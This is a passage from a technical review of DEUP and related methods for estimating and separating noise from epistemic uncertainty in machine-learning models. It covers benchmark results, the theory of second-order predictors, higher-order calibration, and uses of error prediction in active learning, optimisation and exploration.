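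The rank correlation on SVHN is also an odd measure of error. Because the right answer is zero for every class, the loss on a house number is

−Σ log( 1 − fᵢ(x) )

where fᵢ(x) is the probability that the network gives to class i. It contains nothing but the network's own outputs. Anyone who knew that an image showed a house number could calculate the loss exactly, without an error predictor. The calculation would be useless on a mixture of images, since it would also give a high score to a cat that the network had confidently and correctly recognised. So the test measures whether the error predictor can find the house numbers that the network most confidently mistakes for something else. That is a useful ability, but it is narrower than predicting errors in general, where the correct label varies and nobody knows it.

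### Drug combinations

The second test was a regression problem with real measurements. Some pairs of drugs kill more cancer cells together than their separate effects would suggest, and testing every pair is too expensive. Lahlou and colleagues trained networks to predict a score for this effect from the drugs' chemical structures and their effects on gene activity. They had 1,385 examples, all measured on one cancer cell line, and used 40% for training, 30% for validation and 30% for testing.

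The training procedure differed from the basic algorithm. One network output a mean and a standard deviation, and it was trained on the Gaussian log loss. Half of the training set trained both outputs, and the other half trained only the standard deviation. An extra input marked which half each example came from. The predicted standard deviation includes the error of the mean, as in any network that learns its own noise level. But here the errors in the second half come from examples that did not train the mean, so memorising the first half cannot eliminate them. Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract a noise estimate, so the result describes the total error.

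| Method | Correlation with absolute error | Highest achievable correlation | Outcomes inside the 68% interval | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 0.56 | 11.4% | −20.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.59 | 10.8% | −14.3 |
| DUE | 0.12 | 0.15 | 15.2% | −13.0 |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 0.63 | 36.1% | −3.5 |

These are averages over three seeds. The first column gives the Pearson correlation, not the rank correlation. It cannot reach 1 even for perfect estimates, because each error is partly random. To find the limit, Lahlou and colleagues drew random errors from Gaussians with the predicted standard deviations and measured how well those errors correlated with the predicted standard deviations. DEUP reached 75% of its limit and the ensemble 50%. DUE reached 80%, but it gave nearly the same uncertainty to every drug pair, so its limit was low and the percentage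 varied greatly between seeds.

DEUP came by far the closest to estimating the correct size of the errors, but its intervals were still too narrow. Its 68% intervals contained only 36% of outcomes. If the errors were Gaussian, DEUP's standard deviations would be about half as large as they should be, and the ensemble's about a seventh.

The comparison of intervals is biased towards DEUP, however. The ensemble and the dropout network were trained on squared error and had no noise output, so their intervals reflect only disagreement between predictions, whereas DEUP's also include noise. An ensemble whose members also learned a noise level would have been a fairer baseline. The ensemble also had only three networks, and dropout used only three passes. The correlation with absolute error is better evidence because it does not reward wide intervals, but it may still reflect differences in noise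 between drug pairs. The gain from 0.30 to 0.47 is encouraging but imprecise, since it comes from about 415 test pairs and three seeds.

### Tests by other researchers

*When Alpha Breaks* (2026) adapts DEUP to a model that ranks stocks. The loss is the distance between a stock's predicted and actual percentile among all stocks on the same date. A follow-up, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), describes how to train the error predictor on held-out losses from a time series. The history is divided into consecutive periods, and for each period from the twentieth onward, the error predictor trains only on losses from earlier periods, so a period's own errors can't influence its uncertainty estimates.

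The estimates in *When Alpha Breaks* successfully ranked stocks by how far the model was likely to misplace them, but they were hard to use. Their median correlation with the strength of the model's score was 0.616, so a trader who cut the positions with high uncertainty would mostly have cut the stocks with the strongest predictions. The choice of loss probably explains much of this correlation. Even if the actual ranking were random, a stock predicted at the top would miss by 50 percentile points on average, and one predicted in the middle by only 25. An error predictor that estimates this loss correctly therefore has to give higher values to extreme predictions.

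The largest independent comparison is less favourable to DEUP. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and replaced the outcomes with values of randomly drawn functions plus noise. Because they chose the distribution of the functions, they could calculate which ones were still plausible given the training data. They defined a method's true epistemic uncertainty as its excess risk averaged over those plausible functions, whereas DEUP targets the excess risk under the one true function. A prediction that happens to be right therefore has no excess risk under DEUP's definition, but still counts as uncertain under theirs if the training data did not justify it.

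The study tested 17 methods under 312 conditions, with ten repetitions of each. The average rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 for the worst method to 0.69 for the best. Two variants of Gaussian processes did best, and DEUP was one of the two worst methods. The same two methods ranked last for each of the three families of random functions. The estimates from all the methods, including DEUP, agreed better with the spread of the plausible functions than with the excess risk under the one true function, with which they agreed only weakly.

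Wizgall and colleagues used the basic algorithm, with 80% of the training data for the main predictor and 20% for the error predictor. That left between 67 and 954 held-out examples, with up to 21 input variables. The error predictor had none of the extra features that had been decisive in the image test. The noise estimate was a single constant, the average held-out loss, although the noise varied with the input in three of the four noise settings. Subtracting a constant does not change the ranking, so DEUP ranked inputs by estimated total risk and did not separate noisy inputs from badly predicted ones.

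Noise also makes small excess risks hard to measure. If the excess risk at x is a tenth of the noise variance, estimating it with a standard error of half its size takes nearly 1,000 held-out outcomes near x, because individual squared losses vary so much. In the straight-line example, the excess risk at x = 1 is 44 times the noise variance, and one outcome is enough for the same relative precision. DEUP can therefore find a large error with little data, but it cannot detect small differences in excess risk from a few hundred noisy examples spread over many dimensions.

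The design of the networks also contributed. On part of the benchmark, Wizgall and colleagues limited how much each layer could stretch the differences between inputs, then retuned the networks. The main predictor's error fell by more than half, and DEUP's rank correlation with true epistemic uncertainty rose by 0.11. Several other single-network methods gained about as much, so DEUP would not necessarily have moved up the ranking.

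Wizgall and colleagues also trained each method on white wines and tested whether its epistemic uncertainty could separate red wines from new white ones. DEUP's AUROC was 0.590, barely better than guessing, while a deep ensemble scored 0.968. A simple measure of how far a wine's chemical properties lay from those of the training wines scored 0.982. When they compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the ensemble's AUROC fell to 0.666 and DEUP's to 0.521.

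In the image test, by contrast, DEUP matched the ensemble's AUROC. There the error predictor was trained on classes that the networks had not been trained on, and its inputs included a measure of how typical each image was. In the wine test it had neither. It was trained only on the main predictor's errors on white wines, so it had to extrapolate to estimate errors on anything else.

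## Separating noise from lack of knowledge

DEUP subtracts a noise estimate from the predicted loss, but the losses alone do not show how large the noise is.

### Two worlds with the same losses

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 for a large group of scans. This could be because every scan really has a 50% chance of needing a cast, or because half of them certainly need one and the other half certainly do not, but the model cannot tell them apart.

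| | Ambiguous world | Clear-cut world |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of a cast | 0.5 for every scan | 0 or 1, depending on the scan |
| Share of scans that need a cast | half | half |
| Log loss on each scan | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.693 | 0 |
| Excess risk | 0 | 0.693 |

An error predictor would correctly return 0.693 in both worlds. More data of the same kind may not distinguish them either. Suppose that in the clear-cut world, a separate toss of a fair coin fixed the answer for each possible scan in advance. If no scan appears twice, the labels then have the same distribution as in the ambiguous world, so they give no evidence for one world over the other.

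A clear-cut world usually has some pattern that a better model could find. That model's held-out loss would fall below 0.693, which would prove that some of the original loss was not noise. Apart from sampling error, any model's average held-out loss is therefore an upper limit on the average noise. But failing to find a better model does not prove that all the remaining loss is noise.

To go further, an analyst has to assume something about how outcomes vary between inputs. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that the common solution is to treat outcomes at nearby inputs as roughly interchangeable. In the example of a straight line fitted to a parabola, half the squared difference between an outcome at x = 1 and another at x = 0.99 is 0.0102 on average. This is very close to the true noise variance of 0.01, even though the line fits badly there. But if the true mean jumped up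 and down between neighbouring inputs, this calculation would count the jumps as noise.

### Three ways to set the noise estimate

Lahlou and colleagues consider three cases. In the easiest, the analyst knows there is no noise, for example because a deterministic computer program produces the outcomes. The noise estimate a(x) is then zero, so the predicted loss is the excess risk.

In the second case, the analyst can measure the outcome several times at the same input, as biologists do when they repeat an assay. Under squared loss, the noise is the variance of the outcomes at x. To estimate it without bias from K independent measurements, the analyst sums their squared distances from their own mean and divides by K − 1. Dividing by K would give only (K − 1)/K of the true variance on average, because the measurements lie closer to their own mean than to the true one.

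Suppose two measurements give 4.8 and 5.2, and the main predictor had predicted 5.6:

1. The measurements have a mean of 5.0 and an average squared distance from it of 0.04. Multiplying by 2/(2 − 1) gives a noise estimate of 0.08.
2. The squared losses are 0.64 and 0.16, with an average of 0.40.
3. The estimated excess risk is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32.

Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.36, the squared distance between the prediction and the mean of the measurements. This squared distance is too large on average because the mean of two measurements is noisy.

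A variance estimated from two measurements is very rough. If the noise is Gaussian, its standard error is 1.4 times the true variance. DEUP therefore needs repeated measurements at many inputs, and trains a regression on the corrected variances to obtain a(x). If the noise is the same everywhere, 200 inputs with two measurements each reduce the standard error to 10% of the variance. The repeated measurements must also be independent. If both assays use the same faulty batch of a chemical, they will agree too closely, and DEUP will count the error from the batch as excess risk.

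The noise level that a network learns is a poor choice for a(x) because it includes the model's misfit. At x = 1 in the straight-line example, a noise level fitted around the best line would equal the predicted loss, 0.454, so the estimated excess risk would be zero even though the line misses by 0.667.

In the third case, the analyst has no noise estimate and sets a(x) to zero, so the result is only an upper limit on epistemic uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues consider this limit suitable for ranking inputs when there is no reason to suspect that the noise varies much. They add that people make the same assumption whenever they use the total variance of a Bayesian prediction to measure epistemic uncertainty.

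Ranking two inputs by total risk gives the wrong order of excess risk if the one with less excess risk has enough extra noise to make up the difference. Suppose the noise variance in the straight-line example rises to 0.5 near x = 0.577 and stays at 0.01 elsewhere. The best line does not change, so the total risk is 0.5 at x = 0.577 and 0.454 at x = 1. A program that used total risk to find where the model needs improvement would start at x = 0.577, where the line is exactly right. Total risk is still the right measure for deciding whether to rely on a prediction, because a large error does the same damage whether or not it was avoidable.

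### Models that predict their own uncertainty

A second-order predictor is a single model that represents both kinds of uncertainty by returning a distribution Q over possible probabilities instead of one probability. For a coin, a Q concentrated at 0.5 expresses certainty that the coin is fair, while a Q spread evenly from 0 to 1 means its bias could be anything. Several popular methods train networks to output such distributions by minimising a loss on ordinary labelled data.

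Bengs and colleagues proved that the losses in use do not reward a faithful report of epistemic uncertainty. The basic loss draws a probability θ from Q, scores it against the outcome y, and averages over the draws:

L₂(Q, y) = E_Q[ loss(θ, y) ]

Log loss and squared loss are both convex in θ, so Jensen's inequality gives

loss( E_Q[θ], y ) ≤ E_Q[ loss(θ, y) ]

The left side is the loss of a distribution that puts all its weight on the mean of Q. Replacing Q with this single point therefore never increases the loss, whatever the outcome. For example, if Q gives equal weight to 0.5 and 0.9, its log loss is 0.399 on heads and 1.498 on tails. Putting all the weight on the mean, 0.7, lowers these losses to 0.357 and 1.204. The loss is lowest when the model expresses complete certainty about the probability of heads, regardless of how many tosses it has seen.

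To prevent this, researchers add a penalty of λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues proved that if λ is too large, the uncertainty never disappears, and if λ is too small, the model is certain from the start. For coin tosses under log loss, we can calculate the best Q directly. If h is the fraction of heads, it is

Q(θ) ∝ θ^(h/λ) (1 − θ)^((1−h)/λ)

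This is the Bayesian posterior after 1/λ tosses. With λ = 0.1, the model's uncertainty is right for 10 tosses, even after a million. Setting λ to 1/N after N tosses gives the correct posterior, but then the analyst has supplied the amount of uncertainty. When the inputs vary, the analyst would also need to know how many training examples are relevant to each x.

The paper's simulations illustrate this less well than its theorems do. The reported uncertainty falls as the number of tosses grows, as fast as it would under an ordinary posterior. The results match a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, whereas the theorems concern a penalty applied to every toss. The simulations still show that the amount of uncertainty depends on an arbitrary choice of λ.

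Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then asked whether any other loss could work. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts of ordinary probabilities. For second-order predictions, suppose the forecaster's belief is Q and the report is Q̂. The expected loss is

S(Q̂, Q) = E_{p∼Q} E_{Y∼p}[ L₂(Q̂, Y) ] = Σ p̄(y) L₂(Q̂, y)

where p̄ is the mean of Q. The belief affects the expected loss only through its mean. Imagine one person who is certain that a coin is fair, and another who is certain that it has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. Both expect heads with probability 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss for both of them. No loss can make each of them strictly prefer the honest report, since their honest reports differ.

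This argument rules out strictly proper losses, for which an honest report is the only best one. The theorems in the 2023 paper cover classification and regression, and are also meant to rule out losses for which an honest report merely ties for best. The classification theorem in the January 2023 version is too strong. With two outcomes, the squared error of Q's mean meets the first set of conditions, yet an honest report always ties for best. Every other report with the same mean also ties, including one of complete certainty, so this loss gives no reason to report uncertainty faithfully either.

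### Whether the theorems apply to DEUP

Lahlou and colleagues reply to the 2022 paper that DEUP addresses the concern by conditioning on the dataset, giving the error predictor information about the training data as well as the input x. This does not answer the proof, because Jensen's inequality holds for every dataset. A second-order predictor with a full description of its training data would still minimise the loss by outputting complete certainty.

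DEUP doesn't need this defence, however, because its error predictor outputs one number, an expected loss, rather than a second-order prediction. The expected loss has a true value, which regression on observed losses can recover. Bengs and colleagues also describe DEUP separately from the methods they criticise.

Estimating the noise, a(x), runs into the same problem. In the X-ray example, a predicted loss of 0.693 is correct in both worlds, but a(x) should be 0.693 in the ambiguous world and 0 in the clear-cut one. One label per scan is not enough to tell which value of a(x) is right. DEUP can learn the total risk from ordinary data, but separating that risk into noise and lack of knowledge requires repeated outcomes for the same input or an assumption.

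### What a second label adds

Suppose each scan has two independent labels. The labels disagree on half the scans in the ambiguous world and never in the clear-cut world. If p is a scan's true probability of needing a cast, one label per scan lets us estimate only the average of p over the group. Both labels are positive with probability p², so with pairs we can also estimate the average of p². We can then calculate the variance of p within the group from these two averages.

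Bengs and colleagues (2023) concluded that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and depend on a prior, because each input has only one true probability, so there is no sample of probabilities to observe. But a group of scans that the model cannot tell apart contains many true probabilities, and pairs of labels provide information about how those probabilities vary.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network on pairs of outcomes. The network predicts the first outcome, then predicts the second after seeing the first. If its prediction already matches the true probabilities at x, seeing one outcome should not change what it predicts for the other, because the two are independent. If the prediction does change, the network was missing something. For an answer y, they calculate

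V(y | x) = p(y | x) [ p(y | y, x) − p(y | x) ]

where p(y | y, x) is the predicted probability that the second outcome is y, given that the first was. In the ambiguous world, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. In the clear-cut world, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is the squared distance between the prediction of 0.5 and a true probability of 0 or 1.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the pair predictions are calibrated, V equals the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, averaged over inputs that the model treats alike. They use V to construct confidence intervals for the true probabilities and to detect answers that could not occur. They need no labels for a new input, because the network can use its own answer as the first outcome.

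This guarantee can hold even when the model class does not contain the truth. In a one-dimensional test, the true probability varied too quickly in one region for the models to fit. With a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process became confident there despite fitting badly, whereas the pair method's uncertainty matched the gap between its prediction and the true probability. The guarantee does require calibration on pairs, which a network may not achieve without enough capacity and training data. For two-class problems, Johnson and colleagues also give confidence intervals that hold for a miscalibrated model, if the analyst has a separate calibration set of pairs.

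*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends the method to regression, proves that a pair model trained with one outcome per input can estimate only the total uncertainty. For example, if we copied each label to make a pair, the copies would always agree, and the ambiguous world would look like the clear-cut one.

### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to a set of k independent labels per input, which they call a k-snapshot. Their model predicts a mixture of label distributions, such as "half of these scans have a probability of 0 and half have a probability of 1". The model is higher-order calibrated if, among inputs with the same predicted mixture, the true label distributions occur in the predicted proportions.

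For such a model, the noise estimate equals the average true noise over the group of inputs that receive the same prediction. The epistemic estimate equals the average divergence of those inputs' true distributions from the group's mean. Neither result assumes anything about how the data arise, but both describe a group rather than a single input. If a group contains both ambiguous and clear-cut scans, its noise estimate will be too low for the ambiguous scans and too high for the clear-cut ones.

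The number of labels needed per input depends on the measure of noise. For two classes, one common measure is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. Two labels per input are enough to estimate its average, which is twice the rate at which the two labels disagree. Ordinary entropy requires more labels per input. With k labels per input, the guaranteed error in matching the whole mixture falls only in proportion to 1/√k.

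The simplest procedure groups inputs by an ordinary model's predictions and records the snapshots in each group. With two classes and two labels per input, about 1,000 snapshots per group are enough, by the paper's bound, to estimate their distribution to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With ten classes and five labels per input, the bound rises to about 280,000.

In practice, far fewer can be useful. Ahdritz and colleagues tested the procedure on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. They trained a network on other photographs with one label each, then divided the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence. They used half of the images for calibration, an average of only 50 per group, and the other half for testing. The noise estimates became more accurate as the snapshots included more labels, with a clear benefit from using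 more than two. The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or cropped tightly, which people recognised easily. Those with the largest share of noise were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures that annotators labelled differently.

In many problems, each input can have only one label. For example, a patient has only one outcome. Two doctors can give opinions on the same scan, but their agreement measures how predictable doctors' opinions are, which may differ from how predictable the patient's recovery is.

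*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a weaker condition for second-order predictors, called epistemic calibration. Among inputs for which the model returns the same distribution Q, the event should happen at a rate equal to the mean of Q. This can be tested with one label per input, but it checks only the mean of Q, not its spread. In both X-ray worlds, a model that always returned a point at 0.5 would pass, and so would one that always returned an even mixture of 0 and 1.

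### Noise that a question could remove

Repeated outcomes measure the noise that remains given the recorded input. Suppose many people ask a chatbot "Who won the race?", each with a different race in mind. The correct answers differ, so a method that compares outcomes for the same prompt will count the differences as noise. But the chatbot could remove this noise by asking which race the user means.

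Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, divide the expected loss into three parts to account for this. Let z be the user's full intent, p_z the true distribution of answers given that intent, p the distribution given only the prompt, and q the model's prediction. Under log loss, with H for entropy,

expected loss = E_z[ H(p_z) ] + E_z[ D(p_z ‖ p) ] + D(p ‖ q)

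The first term is the noise that remains once the intent is clear. The second, specification uncertainty, is the expected benefit of clarification. The third is the excess risk that DEUP estimates. If the prompt is equally likely to refer to either of two past races with different winners, the specification uncertainty is 0.693 and the remaining noise is zero. If it clearly refers to a future race between two equally good runners, the specification uncertainty is zero and the remaining noise is 0.693. A system should ask a clarifying question in the first situation and might decline to answer in the second. If DEUP estimated noise from repeated outcomes for the same prompt, it would subtract 0.693 in both.

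Prompts and answers alone are not enough to separate the first two terms, because variation in the answers could come from unknown intents or from chance. Vashurin and colleagues therefore had a language model write five possible clarifications of each input. Their estimates depend on how well these clarifications represent what users mean.

When key information was removed from some passages, specification uncertainty distinguished questions about them from questions about intact passages with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, but the ordinary total uncertainty, calculated without clarifications, already reached 0.73 to 0.78. The benefit was larger on questions that were ambiguous to begin with, where specification uncertainty scored 0.60 to 0.67 and the ordinary total was no better than guessing. In all six comparisons, the remaining noise was less useful than the ordinary noise estimate for detecting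 wrong answers to clear questions.

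## Predicting errors while the main model keeps learning

Lahlou and colleagues find DEUP most interesting for programs that choose their own training data. In active learning, a program picks which inputs people should label, so that a model becomes accurate with few labels. In sequential model optimisation, it searches for the input that maximises a function that is expensive to evaluate, such as the effect of a drug combination in a laboratory test. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

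Optimisation and reinforcement learning must both balance exploitation (trying what already looks good) with exploration (trying what the model knows little about). An optimiser usually does this with an acquisition function, a score that combines a candidate's predicted value with its uncertainty. Errors in the uncertainty therefore lead the program to collect the wrong data.

### Moving targets and no spare data

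One problem with training an error predictor in this setting is that records of past errors go out of date. Suppose the main predictor misses by 0.6 at x = 2, a squared loss of 0.36. Refitting it with that outcome in the training set will usually make its error there much smaller. An error predictor trained on the old loss would still predict 0.36 at x = 2 and keep sending the program back to an input it had already dealt with.

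The fixed-data version of DEUP also needs held-out examples, but here each outcome may take a day of laboratory work, which makes it too valuable to set aside.

### Scoring each point before training on it

DEUP avoids the need for a held-out set by computing the main predictor's loss on each new point before adding that point to the training set. This makes it a held-out loss.

To deal with the moving targets, Lahlou and colleagues give the error predictor the same kinds of features as in the image test, which describe the current training set around x:

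- an estimate of the density of the training data at x
- the variance at x of a model that provides one, such as a Gaussian process or an ensemble
- a bit that records whether x is in the training set

The input x itself is optional. A record now links a loss to a situation, such as "high variance and little data nearby", and it can stay valid after the model changes. The whole loop is:

```
D = starting data
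E = features and losses from splits of D
repeat until the budget runs out:
    fit the main predictor f and the features φ on D
    fit the error predictor e on E
    choose x using f(x) and u(x) = e(φ(x)) − a(x)
    measure the outcome y at x
    add ( φ(x), loss(y, f(x)) ) to E
    add (x, y) to D
```

Suppose the error predictor's only feature is a Gaussian process's variance, and the function has no noise. In the first round, the variance at x = 2 is 0.01, the model predicts 1.0 and the measured value is 1.6. The program adds the pair (0.01, 0.36) to E and then adds the point (2, 1.6) to D. In the second round, the refitted curve passes through 1.6 and the variance at x = 2 is almost zero, so the error predictor returns a small value there. At x = 5, far from any data, the variance is still 0.01. The estimated error rises there, and at other inputs with a similar variance, because E now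 contains a loss of 0.36 at that variance.

Lahlou and colleagues score each new point with only the latest version of the main predictor. Scoring it with every earlier version as well would give 1,275 losses after 50 acquisitions instead of 50, but the program would have to store all 50 versions.

The error predictor needs some losses to train on before the program has acquired any new points, and random splits of the starting data supply them, much as in cross-validation. In the optimisation experiments, Lahlou and colleagues split the starting data in half, trained a model on one half, and recorded its losses on both. They then swapped the halves, and repeated the whole procedure with a new split. Each starting point produced four records, two of them from models that had trained on it. These training losses are included to teach the error predictor that uncertainty is low at inputs the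 program has already measured. Without them the third feature would be useless, since its value is the same for every newly acquired point. With six starting points, each of these early models trained on only three examples.

### Searching for a maximum

The optimisation experiments all used expected improvement as the acquisition function. If b is the best value found so far, it is

EI(x) = E[ max(0, Y − b) ]

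where Y is a Gaussian guess at the function's value at x. Its mean comes from the main predictor and its spread from the uncertainty estimate. Suppose b is 1 and the predicted value at some input is 0.9. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected improvement is 0.0004. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it is 0.153, about 360 times as much. A model that is too sure of itself will therefore ignore this input and keep searching around the best point it has.

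In the first experiment, Lahlou and colleagues searched for the highest peak of a one-dimensional function designed to have several. They ran the comparison five times, each time starting every method from the same new set of six points. Expected improvement with a Gaussian process needed more than 50 further evaluations on average to find the peak, and did worse than random search, which is hard to beat on a short interval. Dropout and an ensemble of three networks got stuck easily. Only DEUP consistently found the maximum within 56 evaluations, both here and on a two-dimensional function.

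In this comparison, DEUP differed from the ordinary Gaussian process in both its main predictor and its uncertainty estimate. Its main predictor was a neural network, and its error predictor received x and the variance of a separate Gaussian process. Some of DEUP's advantage may therefore come from the network's better predictions.

The next experiment is a cleaner comparison because both methods used a Gaussian process as the main predictor. DEUP's error predictor took only the logarithm of the Gaussian process's variance as input. The task was to maximise the 10-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test with a single highest point surrounded by many smaller peaks. Each of three runs began with 20 points. DEUP consistently reached the global maximum, while the ordinary method got stuck on a smaller peak.

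Lahlou and colleagues also added DEUP to TuRBO, a leading optimiser for high-dimensional problems that fits several local Gaussian processes instead of one global one. With 120 evaluations in total, TuRBO with DEUP found higher values than TuRBO alone for every number of dimensions they tried, and the gap was larger in high dimensions. They again used three runs per setting, and all the functions in these tests were artificial and noise-free.

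Several of DEUP's developers also worked on *RECOVER identifies synergistic drug combinations in vitro through sequential model optimization* (Bertin, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2023), which used laboratory experiments to search for pairs of drugs that work unusually well together against a breast cancer cell line. The team tested less than 5% of 2,916 candidate pairs over five rounds. In the last two rounds, 20–30% of the chosen pairs had a synergy score above 40. In an earlier large screen, no single drug had reached that level in more than 12% of its pairs on the same cell line. But the uncertainty estimates used to choose the pairs came from disagreement among 36 networks. The team tried a method similar to DEUP only in simulations, so the laboratory results are evidence for sequential search and not for error prediction.

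### What the variance feature can and cannot add

In the Ackley experiment, DEUP's error predictor only converted a model's variance, the quantity DEUP is meant to improve on, into an expected loss. If a larger variance always gives a larger expected loss, the conversion doesn't change how the candidates rank by uncertainty, so a program that always measured the most uncertain input would choose the same next point with or without it. Expected improvement can choose a different point after the conversion because it weighs the size of the uncertainty against the predicted value.

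DEUP can therefore repair a variance that is too small overall, as in the toy example with a gap in the data. It needs features other than the variance to find inputs where the variance is low but the error is high. An ablation on the one-dimensional function compared subsets of x, density, variance and the bit, again with five runs each. The input x alone was not enough, but adding it to the other features could help. In the Ackley experiment, adding x made the results worse because the error predictor overfitted. A few dozen losses can cover a short interval but are sparse in 10 dimensions, where a rule based on one number is much easier to learn.

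### When the error predictor chooses its own training data

The error predictor helps choose the points whose losses it will later train on, and this feedback corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. If its estimate at x is too high, the program will probably measure there, find a smaller loss than predicted and lower the estimate. The program is unlikely to measure at points where the estimate is too low, so those mistakes can last.

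The dataset features help because one surprising loss raises the estimate at all inputs in a similar situation, but the program must first sample a point where such a loss occurs. In the earlier straight-line example, a program that chose points by their variance took measurements only at the two ends of the range. An error predictor trained on losses from those points would predict that the line fits well and miss the large error in the middle. Including points from the middle in the starting data, or choosing a small share of points at random, would probably have exposed the problem.

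Even a perfect error estimate may be a poor guide to which inputs to label. The most useful label is the one that most reduces the retrained model's average error over all inputs, and selecting inputs by this criterion is called expected error reduction. Labeling an input x with large excess risk may not reduce the average error much, since x may be a rare kind of input or one that the model cannot learn.

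Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this on images that many people had labelled, so they could calculate the excess risk from the spread of the labels instead of estimating it. On seven collections, including microscope images and plankton, they trained networks with one label per image and selected new images by the current network's excess risk. On six of the seven, accuracy averaged over the labelling rounds was lower than with random selection, by up to 7.4%. When they trained on the full distribution of labels, the differences were smaller, and each method did better on some collections. On a collection of faces labelled with guesses of age, selecting by excess risk beat random selection by 2.8% or 7.5%, depending on the labels used for training. Selecting by simpler scores, such as the entropy of the network's own prediction, generally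 worked better than selecting by excess risk.

The straight line shows how this can happen. Suppose a program knows the exact excess risk and always measures where it is largest. It will end up taking half its measurements at x = 0 and half at the two ends, which puts the line at a height of 0.5. Compared with spreading the measurements evenly, this lowers the largest error from 0.667 to 0.5 but raises the average squared error from 0.089 to 0.117. Always measuring where the error is largest helps avoid very large errors, but it is a bad way to lower the average. This is less of an objection to DEUP in optimisation, where the model doesn't need to be accurate everywhere.

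### Exploring by trial and error

Lahlou and colleagues also tried DEUP on CartPole, a simple reinforcement learning task in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A network Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. Its training target is the reward just received plus its own estimate of what will follow. A second network predicts the squared difference between Q and this target from the density of past data at s, with one output per action. After a warm-up period, the program usually takes the action with the highest value of

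Q(s, a) + κ E(s, a)

where E is the predicted squared error and κ sets the strength of exploration. Over five runs, this program lost less reward relative to ideal play, and improved faster, than three alternatives: occasional random actions, dropout, and an ensemble-like method called Bootstrapped DQN.

Lahlou and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it departs from their own rule about held-out losses. The program stores past steps in a memory and trains both networks on small batches drawn from it, so the error network can learn from losses on steps that Q has already trained on. They argue that the targets keep moving in reinforcement learning, so old data behave much like new data. This is plausible early in training, but less so as the targets settle. The target also contains Q's own estimate, so a small difference between Q's prediction and the target shows only that the estimates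 at successive states are consistent, not that they are right.

Exploring where a second network predicts errors is an older idea than DEUP. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) placed a simulated agent in a room with a few objects and gave it no goal. One network, the world model, learned how the agent's actions related to what it saw. Another, the self-model, learned to predict the world model's loss for each possible action, and the agent favoured actions with a high predicted loss. The agent first learned how its own movements changed its view, then began to seek out and gather the objects.

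### A rover on soft slopes

*Explore Where It Matters* (Levy, Bouton and colleagues, 2026) adapted the self-model to a 75-kilogram rover built to study driving on steep, loose ground. The rover can climb such slopes by shifting its weight and swinging its front wheels in a crawling motion. It starts with a world model trained in simulation and corrects that model while driving, because simulators do not capture how the soil gives way.

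At each step, the planner generates many possible action sequences and predicts the outcome of each. The error predictor then estimates how wrong those predictions are likely to be. It sorts future losses into six bins with values τ from 0 to 0.8 and gives each bin a probability p, so the predicted loss is Σ pⱼ τⱼ. The planner adds 0.8 times this number to the predicted task reward and executes the first action of the resulting plan. The loss gives extra weight to errors in quantities that affect the reward, so an error in forward movement counts for more than one in the height of distant ground.

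This system has no dataset features. Each time it draws a stretch of recent driving from memory, it recalculates the loss with the current world model. This keeps the targets up to date, but many of them come from data that the world model has already trained on. DEUP's recorded losses, by contrast, are held out but come from older models.

Levy and colleagues simulated 100 rovers whose original training included no slopes and 100 whose original training included slopes only on firm ground. The table gives the success rate on the fifth attempt at a 20-degree slope and the average energy used until the first success.

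| Version | Success, no slopes seen | Energy (kJ) | Success, firm ground only | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91% | 50.3 | 89% | 51.6 |
| No exploration bonus | 85% | 56.5 | 85% | 61.0 |
| No reward weighting | 73% | 80.9 | 86% | 60.4 |
| Neither | 61% | 78.7 | 87% | 57.3 |

In the full system, the exploration bonus raised the success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points, though it also saved a useful amount of energy. The reward weighting mattered more than the bonus for rovers that had never encountered a slope. Rovers trained on firm ground succeeded almost as often without the bonus or the weighting as they did with the full system.

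Other exploration signals also came close to the full system's performance once they had the same reward weighting. The best of them measures novelty by how poorly one network imitates a second, fixed network on a given input. It reached 88% success and used 53.1 kJ for rovers that had never encountered a slope, and its confidence interval for energy overlapped with the full system's. Predicting the loss directly instead of sorting it into bins lowered the success rate from 91% to 82%.

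After training on firm ground, the real rover climbed a 15-degree slope of damp artificial Mars soil on its third attempt. After training without slopes, it succeeded on its fifth. The system can therefore adapt on real soil within a few attempts, but Levy and colleagues did not run the real rover without the exploration bonus, so it is unknown how much the error predictor contributed.

### Exploration that gets stuck on noise

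Neither the simulated agent nor the rover subtracts a noise estimate. Haber and colleagues acknowledge the risk that an agent seeking large errors may fixate on something it can never learn to predict. The standard example is a television showing static.

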